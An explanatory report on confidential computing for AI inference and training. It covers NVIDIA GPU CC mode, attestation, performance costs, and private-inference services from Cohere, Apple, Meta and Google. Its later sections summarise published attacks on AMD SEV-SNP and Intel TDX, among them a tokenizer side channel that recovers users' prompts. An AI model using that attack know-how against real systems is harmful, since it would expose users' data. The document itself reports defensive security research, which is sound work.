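# Confidential computing and GPU trusted execution environments for AI workloads

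## What does confidential computing protect, and how does it extend to a GPU?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let people run programs on a computer they do not control while keeping the code and data secret from whoever operates it. It is used mainly in the public cloud, where a provider's administrators, or an intruder who gains their privileges, can ordinarily read everything in the memory of the rented machines. Intel and AMD first built the protection into their server CPUs. In 2023, NVIDIA extended it to GPUs, the chips that train and run large AI models, beginning with the H100.

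Encryption has long protected data on disk and on the network, but a CPU or GPU normally works on plaintext. A program therefore has to decrypt its data before using them, and its inputs, results and keys are readable in memory while it runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body at the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by moving the computation into a hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE) that can prove what it runs (cited in Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Fully homomorphic encryption is a purely mathematical alternative that computes directly on ciphertext, but its slowness has kept it from broad use (Wilke, 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*).

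### Isolation on the CPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine. The design treats the host, which is everything outside the TEE, as untrusted. The host consists of the server, its operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and its administrators.

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protects a single process, and usually only part of a program, because the developer picks out the sensitive routines and leaves the rest outside. AMD's SEV-SNP (2020) and Intel's TDX (announced in 2021) protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), with its own operating system, libraries and applications. Existing cloud workloads can move into a CVM without a rewrite, which Wilke says is why recent development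 has favored CVMs over SGX. However, a CVM requires trusting much more code, because the protected environment includes all the guest system's drivers and libraries, along with any flaws in them. NVIDIA's GPUs work only with the virtual-machine designs.

All three restrict what other software may do with the protected memory and have a unit in the CPU's memory controller that encrypts data on its way to the memory modules. Someone who pulls out a module gets ciphertext. An attacker might still alter the ciphertext, or record it and put the old version back later, undoing whatever the program has written since. Integrity means that the hardware detects altered memory, and freshness means that it detects old contents put back in place.

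The original SGX protected both integrity and freshness, which limited it to small amounts of memory. Intel and AMD gave up freshness and most integrity protection in later designs to support the memory sizes that servers need. TDX keeps a 28-bit check value in the same memory modules as the data it protects, while SEV-SNP and the newer, scalable SGX have no cryptographic check. To compensate, SGX and TDX prevent host software from reading or writing the ciphertext, while SEV-SNP prevents it only from writing. These access rules restrict software but not a device wired to a memory module, and several attacks exploit this gap.

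### Who counts as an attacker

Confidential computing is chiefly meant to protect a workload from the cloud operator, who controls the host software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, gives the fullest independent account of how NVIDIA's version works. In its threat model, the operator can replace the boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, watch and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or reassign a GPU from one virtual machine to another. A remote intruder who breaks into the host gains at most the same powers, so the same defenses apply. They don't protect against an intruder who gets in through the protected program itself, for example by exploiting a bug in an inference server that answers requests from the internet.

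Confidential computing only partly protects against someone with physical access to the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in the threat model, such as those using interposers. These are small circuit boards that an attacker places between a processor and a memory module, or on the bus to the GPU, to read or disturb the traffic. They exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks. Gu and colleagues class opening a chip package to probe the wires inside as sophisticated, and doing so has a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its deployment documentation, is more cautious and lists physical attacks as not covered, without distinguishing basic from sophisticated ones. It also excludes side channels, which leak information through timing, cache use or access patterns without breaking the encryption.

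Availability is outside the threat model altogether. An operator can always cut the power or the network, or refuse to start the machine.

### CC mode on the H100

A CVM treats every attached device as untrusted. Disks and network cards only store or carry data, so the CVM can encrypt the data first. A GPU has to decrypt the data to compute on it, so it needs its own TEE, and the two TEEs need a protected channel across PCIe, the bus that connects them.

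NVIDIA's engineers started from copy protection for films. Their GPUs could already isolate an area of memory for decoded video, and any engine reading from that area would fault if it tried to write outside it. On the Ampere generation, which preceded the H100, the engineers reused this idea in new firmware that let only one security processor move data out of the protected area, after encrypting it. This prototype, Ampere Protected Memory, kept data secret but not code, and did not protect the integrity of either. Microsoft offered it to selected Azure customers as a preview. Full support required changes to the chip itself, which the engineers requested late in the H100's development, and early access opened in July 2023.

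NVIDIA has not published a full specification of CC mode, its name for confidential computing on the GPU. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from the closed-source ones, and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their account of what happens inside the GPU is therefore partly inference. NVIDIA's patents and one of its conference talks differ on which of two security processors switches the mode on.

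The sequence begins when an administrator stores a setting on the GPU, which takes effect at the next reset. As the GPU starts, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the firmware of a small controller, the Foundation Security Processor. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM then places the firmware for a larger controller, the GPU System Processor, in unprotected memory and passes its location to the Foundation Security Processor. The host could tamper with that copy but would gain little, because the Foundation Security Processor copies the first piece of code into the GPU and verifies NVIDIA's signature before running it. That code then does the same for the rest of the firmware.

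Next, the driver and the GPU System Processor open a session under SPDM, an industry protocol by which devices identify themselves and agree on keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which both sides calculate the same master secret from the messages they swap, while an eavesdropper who sees every message cannot. From that secret they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic, 44 in all on an H100:

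| Engine in the GPU | Keys | Traffic they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2, a security processor | 6 | One encryption key and one signing key each for user programs, the kernel drivers and the wiping of memory |
| Copy engines, which move bulk data | 32 | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels (user and kernel) |

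Most of the GPU's memory becomes what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives 90 percent as an example. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, the hardware blocks it from all memory outside. Only engines that encrypt outgoing data can move data across the region's boundary.

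The host can normally reach the GPU's control registers and memory through address windows on the PCIe bus, but in CC mode a firewall restricts this access. To test the restriction, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulated an attacker and read the entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, though 1,042 locations still held values. Some registers have to stay open so that the host can manage the card, but NVIDIA has not documented which ones, and the researchers ask it to do so. CC mode also disables the debugging port and the GPU's performance counters, from which an observer might infer what a program is doing.

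Because the direct routes are closed, the CVM and the GPU exchange data through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, a staging area in unprotected memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts the data using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and places them in the buffer, and the receiver fetches and decrypts them. AES-GCM also produces a tag, a short code that only a holder of the key can compute. If anyone changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The sender also encrypts each message with a new initialization vector, a number that both ends count separately. If an attacker records message 5 and replays it in place of message 9, the GPU tries to decrypt it with number 9 and the tag does not match. The data sent between CPU and GPU therefore have the integrity and freshness that the CVM's own main memory largely lacks, but Gu and colleagues found some of the surrounding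 bookkeeping exposed. The extra encryption and copying also reduce speed somewhat.

Data inside the H100's memory are in plaintext, guarded only by access control, according to Gu and colleagues. Some descriptions of CC mode wrongly say that this memory is encrypted. NVIDIA's reasoning is that the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, where an interposer cannot reach it, and opening the package is one of the excluded attacks. The newer Blackwell generation seems to follow the same logic. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory chips sit outside the package, encrypts traffic to them. There is nothing similar in the notes about the B200, a data-center model with its memory inside the package, so it is safer to assume that its memory also holds plaintext.

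### Attestation

A customer can rely on these protections only if they can tell a GPU in CC mode from one with the protection off, or from software that imitates a GPU. Attestation lets them check this through a report, signed with a key in the chip, that identifies which hardware, firmware and software are running.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. At boot, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign the reports. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured code or setting changes. A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to the device key and then, through two intermediate certificates, to NVIDIA's root certificate. A verifier program, which may run in the CVM or as a remote service, checks each signature and queries an NVIDIA server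 to find out whether the company has revoked any certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver might supply a false one.

The verifier then requests the report, which holds 64 measurements, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files for its drivers and GPU firmware. Attestation fails if any measurement doesn't match. If they all match, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the GPU accepts work only after that. Genuine hardware can also fail attestation. For example, a GPU fails if it is in NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on.

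A GPU's attestation report is of little use without one from the CPU, because software in the CVM holds the session keys and controls what the GPU runs. Intel's documentation therefore recommends attesting both together.

Attestation identifies the code that is running but does not show that the code is secure. A matching hash shows that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA released, but that firmware may still have flaws, and few outsiders can look for them because most of it is closed. The customer's own software, such as an inference server, can also pass attestation and still have a security hole. The check usually happens once, at startup, so it does not detect a program compromised later. On the GPU side, attestation depends entirely on NVIDIA, which burns in the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service, so a customer who does not trust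 NVIDIA cannot turn to another party for verification.

### Several GPUs

The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so they run on several GPUs that exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper, the generation of the H100, NVIDIA supports this with Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single CVM. Traffic between the CPU and GPUs still goes through encrypted staging buffers, but NVIDIA left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. This gives little to an operator with only software access, because no other virtual machine shares the GPUs or switches, but someone with a probe on the links could read the traffic.

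Blackwell hardware encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, though software support arrived after the chips. The August 2025 white paper describes encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one CVM, while that month's release notes still limited the B200 to one GPU per CVM. In the developer-forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists this encryption for both the B200 and the B300. For Rubin, the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

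Two newer standards may eventually make the staging buffer unnecessary. TDISP lets a CVM give a device access to its private memory after attesting it, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must support both. Blackwell was designed with the standards in mind, but Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with the 590 driver, and that Linux gained its first support for the link encryption only in February 2026.

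### A model and a prompt, end to end

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on servers in a hospital's data center, and doctors will send the model patient notes. The company should not see the notes, the hospital should not get the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run it), and the contractor who operates the servers should not get either.

The first step is to move the weights, which NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes. The company encrypts them, builds and signs a disk image for the CVM, and deposits the decryption key with a key-management service, along with a policy that names the approved hardware, firmware and image. The encrypted weights go onto the server's disks. At this point the company and the key service's administrators could read the weights, but neither the contractor nor a thief who took the disks could.

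The contractor now starts a CVM from the image. The contractor could start the wrong image, so the image does not contain the key. A verifier sends the CVM a nonce, a random number used only once. The CVM returns evidence from the CPU, evidence from the GPU and measurements of the disk image, all bound to that nonce so that an old response cannot be passed off as new. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the service sends the key into the CVM over an encrypted channel, a step called key release. The host relays the messages but cannot read the secrets in them.

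Inside the CVM, the inference server decrypts the weights into private memory, where any software in the CVM can read them but the host cannot. The driver encrypts them again with a copy-engine key and puts them in the staging buffer, where the host can copy only the ciphertext. A copy engine transfers them to the GPU, checks the tag and decrypts them into the protected region. The weights are in plaintext there, accessible to the programs that the CVM runs on the GPU and to anyone able to open the chip package and probe the chip while it runs.

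A doctor's prompt leaves the browser under TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. If that encryption ends at a gateway in front of the CVM, whoever runs the gateway can read the prompt. If it ends inside the CVM, the prompt passes through the network and the host only as ciphertext. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* therefore puts every component that handles plaintext prompts or responses inside the attested boundary. The doctor's software should also check the attestation before sending anything. Some commercial services support this check, including one from the AI company Cohere that lets clients verify a combined CPU and GPU result.

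The prompt moves from the CVM through the staging buffer to the GPU, as the weights did. The GPU then computes the reply. If the model runs on a single GPU, all intermediate results stay in the protected region. If it spans eight H100s, some intermediate results cross NVLink unencrypted, where a probe could read them. A copy engine encrypts the output, and the CVM decrypts it and sends it to the doctor over TLS. The host has read none of this data, but it has seen when messages passed and roughly how large they were.

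The remaining risk is the inference server, which the AI company wrote and which must read every prompt in plaintext. It could log the notes or send them to the company. The hardware does not prevent this, and NVIDIA lists both a malicious image from the model provider and logging by the application among the risks that confidential computing does not address. The hospital has to rely on controlling the network paths out of the CVM, on agreed logging rules and, where the stakes justify it, on a review of the source code whose measurements the attestation confirms. When the session ends, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again.

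## How much speed does it cost, and who uses it?

CC mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, because the compute engines work on plaintext. The slowdown comes from communication across the protected region's boundary. A workload that crosses the boundary constantly can lose more than a third of its speed, but the loss is almost nothing when crossings are rare.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured these slowdowns on one server with an Intel CPU and eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, once in a TDX CVM with CC mode on and once in an ordinary virtual machine with it off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) generated per second. Default configurations lost 30 to 40 percent, and most training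 runs on eight GPUs took 10 to 13 percent longer. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, though they publish the unfavorable results too.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Software | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, 1 GPU | SGLang inference server as shipped | 34–39% less throughput |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, 1 GPU | SGLang with patches for CC mode | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
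| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 4 GPUs | SGLang with patches | 1.5% less throughput |
| The same model, 8 GPUs | SGLang with patches | About 3% less throughput |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers, 8 GPUs | Megatron | 13% longer per step |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | Megatron | 24% longer per step |

### Where the time goes

A language model generates text one token at a time. In each of these decode steps, the GPU runs many kernels, which are small programs the CPU submits one after another. A submission took 3.45 microseconds (µs) with CC mode off and 15.7 µs with it on, because the command then has to pass through the encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor. The extra 12 µs or so matters only because a single step can need nearly two hundred submissions.

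To isolate this overhead, Asad and Grunseid wrote a bare test program that imitates a decode step for eight simultaneous requests and makes 181 submissions. The step took 2,644 µs without CC mode and 6,358 µs with it, an increase of 140 percent. When they captured the whole step in a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the CPU launches with a single command, the times were 2,500 and 2,589 µs, an increase of less than 4 percent.

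Their rule of thumb is a penalty of 12 µs per submission. For the test program that gives about 2.2 milliseconds (ms), but the measured gap is 3.7 ms, and they don't explain the rest. Copying the chosen token back to the CPU can't account for it, since that took only about 5 µs in a smaller version of the test. A penalty of 20.5 µs per submission, instead of 12 µs, would produce the full gap. That is plausible, because they call 12 µs a floor and measured about 31 µs per submission when all eight GPUs were in use. The rule fits better on vLLM, a widely used inference server, where a step took 2.28 ms longer in CC mode and the rule predicts 2.2 ms for roughly 185 submissions. The rule is a good guide to what needs fixing, but it doesn't give operators an exact forecast.

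The 34 to 39 percent loss on stock SGLang has a related cause. After each step the CPU must read back the new token. An ordinary server does this while the GPU works on the next step, but in CC mode the software waits for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. With 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilization fell from 74 to 57 percent. Moving the copy to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about what it was without CC mode. Comparing the table's 39 percent with its under 1 percent somewhat overstates the benefit of the patches, because the second figure comes from a much larger model, whose longer steps would hide more of the delay even without them. In June 2026 these changes were not yet standard in the main inference servers, so an operator who only switched CC mode on would get the slower result.

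Bulk copies from the CPU to the GPU are limited to about 10 gigabytes per second. One CPU core does all the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads does not help. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers occupies 140 gigabytes, so loading it takes about 14 seconds. The same paper also gives a speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second, against 51.6 without CC mode, and does not explain the discrepancy. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, loading the model would take 40 seconds instead of less than 3. Either delay is tolerable for a server that loads its model once and keeps it in GPU memory, but would be a problem for a service that often swaps models or moves part of its working data to the CPU's memory.

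When a model spans several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. The effect on a whole workload depends on how much time its GPUs spend exchanging data. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer and the GPUs then combine their results. These exchanges are heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so workloads with short replies slow down most. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4 percent of its throughput when replies were 256 tokens long and 1.1 percent when they were 2,048, though the second figure was nearer 3 percent in repeated runs. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94 percent of the throughput.

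Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results throughout. The headline range of 10 to 13 percent excludes the run with 8-bit numbers, where each step took 24 percent longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to communication taking up a larger share of the step and recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

### Why published figures differ

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith found a larger penalty. They rented single-GPU machines from Google Cloud and sent them requests at a fixed rate. In CC mode, requests took 21 percent longer on average with Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 percent longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B, depending on the measure.

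A user of a normally loaded service would not see these delays. Even without CC mode, Mistral-7B took 280 seconds on average to produce its first token. The researchers sent ten requests per second to a GPU that, in their second experiment, completed at most about 1.5 per second, so most of the measured time was probably spent in a queue, which lengthens whenever the server slows down. Throughput is the better comparison. With CC mode on, it fell by 15 percent for Mistral-7B and 17 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues report 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the slower speed instead of the faster one.

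That is still several times the 1 to 3 percent on the B200. The GPU is a generation older, but software may matter more. Wang and colleagues do not name their inference server or record where the time went, and an unpatched server could cause a loss of this size by itself. Their models are also small, so any fixed delay per step takes up a larger share of the total time. This may be why Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more speed than Mistral-7B despite being larger overall. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less computation per token. For similar machines, the researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity and then testing with real traffic.

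The overhead also depends on the number of simultaneous requests. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 under TDX and reported a throughput overhead of 62.8 percent with one request at a time and 35.0 percent with 64, because requests in a batch share the overhead of each submission. Longer prompts had a similar effect. The delay before the first token was 38 percent greater with a 32-token prompt but only 11 percent greater with 1,024 tokens.

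*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early H100 benchmark, found a speed loss of under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model. The drivers and inference servers have changed since, so those percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Services that shield users' prompts

An AI company can normally read the prompts its customers send. Several companies now run services meant to prevent even their own staff from reading them.

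Cohere added an encrypted tier to Model Vault, its dedicated hosting service for businesses, in September 2026 at no extra charge, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service runs in a CVM under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA GPU in CC mode. The customer's software checks an attestation result from Intel's Trust Authority service, then encrypts each prompt with a key that only the TEE can use.

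Cohere says customers need not trust it or the cloud provider. Customers still have to trust the chip makers, Intel's attestation service and some closed-source firmware, and they depend on inference software that Cohere supplies. The company describes its virtual-machine build and container images as open source, but Kerner reports that it has yet to publish the full serving stack, which would let auditors check that the stack does not log prompts. It was also unclear at launch whether attestation happens on every request or only when the machine starts. Side channels remain a risk, and the TDXRay attack used them to recover prompts.

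Apple, Google and Meta run consumer services that send requests through a relay operated by another company, which hides the user's network address, and use anonymous credentials in place of account names. These measures are meant to stop an attacker who has compromised one server from directing a chosen person's requests to it. The three services differ most in how much outsiders can check.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It began in 2024 on servers with Apple chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). The GPUs are from the Blackwell generation (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

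At a conference that month, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, argued that confidential computing is not enough on its own (Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026)). Apple therefore also verifies the host's software, which makes it harder for an operator to mount a side-channel attack from outside the CVM. Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the fleet, which would expose a substituted server. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so subverting one is not enough.

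Outsiders can inspect the compiled software, and Apple has promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode. In August 2026, Apple paid $150,000 for a flaw that let an attacker write files with full system privileges and redirect telemetry (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). Users still have to trust Apple most of all, because their devices accept whatever software it approves. On Google Cloud, they also rely on Intel, NVIDIA and Google for the hardware, and on Google for its physical security. When Apple announced the expansion, it said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

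Meta's Private Processing summarizes WhatsApp messages, suggests replies and runs the app's Incognito Chat. It uses NVIDIA H100s and AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the phone will connect only to software whose fingerprint appears in a log kept by the network company Cloudflare, so Meta can't give one user a special version without leaving an entry there. Eligible researchers can examine the program files and the list of authorized machines, but the models and system prompts stay private. Users can export a report of what their phone sent and which attestation it received.

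The white paper describes two of the system's weak points. First, NVLink traffic between H100s is unencrypted, and Meta relies partly on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. Second, if the AI needs a web search, a query derived from the user's prompt leaves the TEE in plaintext and goes to Meta's ordinary servers, then to a search company. The queries carry no user identity and are limited to 100 characters, with at most five per prompt. Users can turn searching off.

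Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 further issues that outside auditors found before launch, eight of them high severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after the attestation measurement, so a malicious insider could have made it run extra code while attestation still passed. In another, attestation reports contained no nonce from the phone, so an attacker who once stole a report and its connection keys could have impersonated the service indefinitely. Meta fixed both. In total, it fully resolved 16 issues, partly addressed four and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

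Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not fully reproduce Meta's software images from source code, so a researcher looking for a hidden backdoor has to search the compiled programs. Users must therefore trust Meta's software as well as AMD and NVIDIA. NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed the system, says the two chipmakers' protections have "imperfect track records".

Google's Private AI Compute is the hardest of the three to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes AMD SEV-SNP machines in front of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google says the TPU platform offers protection comparable to a TEE. The phone verifies the first server, which passes data to others that Google's systems have attested against internal reference values. Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs, but as of November 2025 it only planned to let outside experts inspect the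 attestation evidence. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the design and parts of the code, but not the AMD platform or the phone apps. Because Google makes the TPUs, writes the software and decides which servers pass, users have to trust it at nearly every point, and trust AMD for the CPUs.

The original design discarded user data at the end of each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a persistent memory that would work across a user's devices. This makes an assistant more useful, but the service must then protect personal data for much longer than one request.

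A provider that cannot read prompts also cannot review them for abuse in the usual way. Meta runs automated checks inside the TEE instead. OpenAI named client-side encryption for ChatGPT as a long-term goal in late 2025, but said that automated systems might still escalate serious cases to a small team of human reviewers. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* objects that a company able to see messages meeting certain criteria could later widen those criteria, and proposes that such services publish verifiable counts of how often reviewers gain access.

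## How well has the protection held up against attack?

Researchers have broken the CPU half of the protection many times. None of the attacks described here reads prompts or weights directly out of an NVIDIA GPU in CC mode, but the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The CVM holds the GPU's session keys, and all data pass through it on the way to the GPU, so an attacker who compromises the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection, as Gu and colleagues note.

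An early attack, Foreshadow (Van Bulck et al., 2018), read SGX's protected memory, including the keys that sign attestation reports, by exploiting the way CPUs run instructions ahead of time. Plundervolt (2019) corrupted SGX calculations by lowering the CPU's voltage, and SGAxe (2020) extracted attestation keys again. Intel responded with new keys and new microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a CPU.

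### Attackers who control the host software

In 2026, researchers published several attacks that break AMD's SEV-SNP from the host, including the five in the table below. AMD sends its fixes to server makers, who pass them on to customers as BIOS updates.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Hypervisor, on a CPU whose cores each run two threads | Microcode, July 2025 |
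| Fabricked (April) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| Staleus (August) | Hypervisor | The same firmware releases |
| Mior (November) | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device such as a graphics card | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall (November) | Hypervisor | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

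StackWarp, Staleus and Skyfall require only control of the hypervisor, so a dishonest operator or a remote intruder who took over the host could use them.

The StackWarp attack targets the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary values and the place to return to after each function call. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes how researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, used a second thread on the same core to rapidly switch the circuit that tracks the top of the stack on and off. The program inside the CVM then used the wrong position in the stack. By controlling the error, the researchers could change the results of functions, skip password checks and take over the whole virtual machine without reading its encrypted memory.

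AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates this flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the industry's severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. The scores are low partly because the scale gives lower scores to flaws that require administrator privileges. That makes sense for ordinary software, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against hostile administrators.

*Fabricked*, *Staleus* and *Mior*, all from ETH Zurich, target the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor inside AMD's chip that sets up SEV-SNP and signs attestation reports. The PSP reaches main memory through the chip's internal interconnect, parts of which the host can configure. At startup, the PSP fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misrouted those writes so that they never arrived, which left the table blank and unable to keep the hypervisor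 out.

AMD fixed that flaw, but *Mior* (2026) achieved a similar result by redirecting the PSP's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads values back to check them, and the card could return the expected values, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* made the PSP bypass the CPU's caches without changing the routing, so the PSP used outdated memory contents and the CPU later overwrote some of what the PSP had written.

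All three attacks let the hypervisor access a CVM's memory by switching on the CVM's debug mode. Customers normally forbid this mode, and the attestation report shows whether it is allowed. Schlüter and Shinde turned on debug mode in a CVM that had already passed attestation, then injected code and biased the Linux random number generator. Fabricked and Mior can also forge attestation. In one Mior test, a malicious CVM produced signed reports containing the launch measurement of a harmless one, which would trick a key-release service that relies on that measurement.

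These attacks are reliable. The debugging attack in Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts. It also worked on CVMs with ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading CVM memory even in encrypted form. For Staleus, AMD says in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* that practical exploitation requires precise timing, while Schlüter and Shinde report a 100 percent success rate. Their evidence is stronger because they demonstrated the attack on two generations of AMD server CPUs.

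Skyfall is harder to use. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, part of the CVM's saved state stays in the CPU's cache, and the host can recover it through a flaw in how the CPU predicts where cached data sits. A team from ETH Zurich and Google obtained a disk-encryption key this way, but only after changing the test machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the CPU's registers. A real attacker would have to stop the CVM from outside at the right moment, and The Hacker News reports that a technique for doing so already exists.

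Customers can check for some of the fixes themselves. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation report should show on a machine patched against Fabricked. A verifier can reject servers with older firmware, but only if someone has set its minimum to that version.

This run of attacks on AMD does not show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues first considered both companies' chips but dropped Intel's because Intel's interconnect checks are proprietary and undocumented, while AMD publishes much of the relevant code. Staleus, at least, cannot work against TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP.

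### Prompts leaked by the tokenizer

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (*TDXRay*, 2026) reconstructed users' prompts from Intel TDX machines without decrypting any memory. They used a side-channel attack that runs entirely in the host's software.

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts each word or piece of a word into a number by looking it up in a table. The tokenizer runs on the CPU, and the location it reads in the table depends on the word. The host cannot read the CVM's memory, but it can find out which pages the CVM accesses and, from the state of the shared cache, which 64-byte lines within them. For an openly available model, the table's layout is public, so the host can work out the words from the sequence of locations.

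The GPU's protection does not help because the prompt leaks before it reaches the GPU. The attack affected all three generations of Intel server CPU tested, and it needs no bug or cooperation inside the CVM. Model weights are less exposed to this technique because a program reads them in much the same order whatever their values are.

Hornetz and colleagues propose two software defenses and one hardware change. The most direct is a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for every input. They built one for Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and found the slowdown acceptable, because running the model still takes most of the time. A monitor inside the CVM could also watch for the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses that the attack causes, though this would only detect the attack, not prevent it. In future CPUs, Intel could label each cache line with the encryption key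 it belongs to, which would remove the conflicts that two of the four measuring techniques rely on.

### Attackers who can touch the hardware

An interposer on the memory bus bypasses the CPU's access controls, so only memory encryption can help against it. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel weakened SGX's encryption when it moved SGX from PCs to servers and raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. AMD's SEV encrypted whole virtual machines from the start and never had cryptographic checks for integrity or freshness.

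| CPU design | Integrity: a cryptographic check detects altered memory | Freshness: the CPU detects old contents put back | The same value encrypts differently each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable SGX | No | No | No |
| TDX, default mode | No | No | No |
| TDX, optional mode | Yes, with a 28-bit check value | No | No |
| SEV-SNP | No | No | No |

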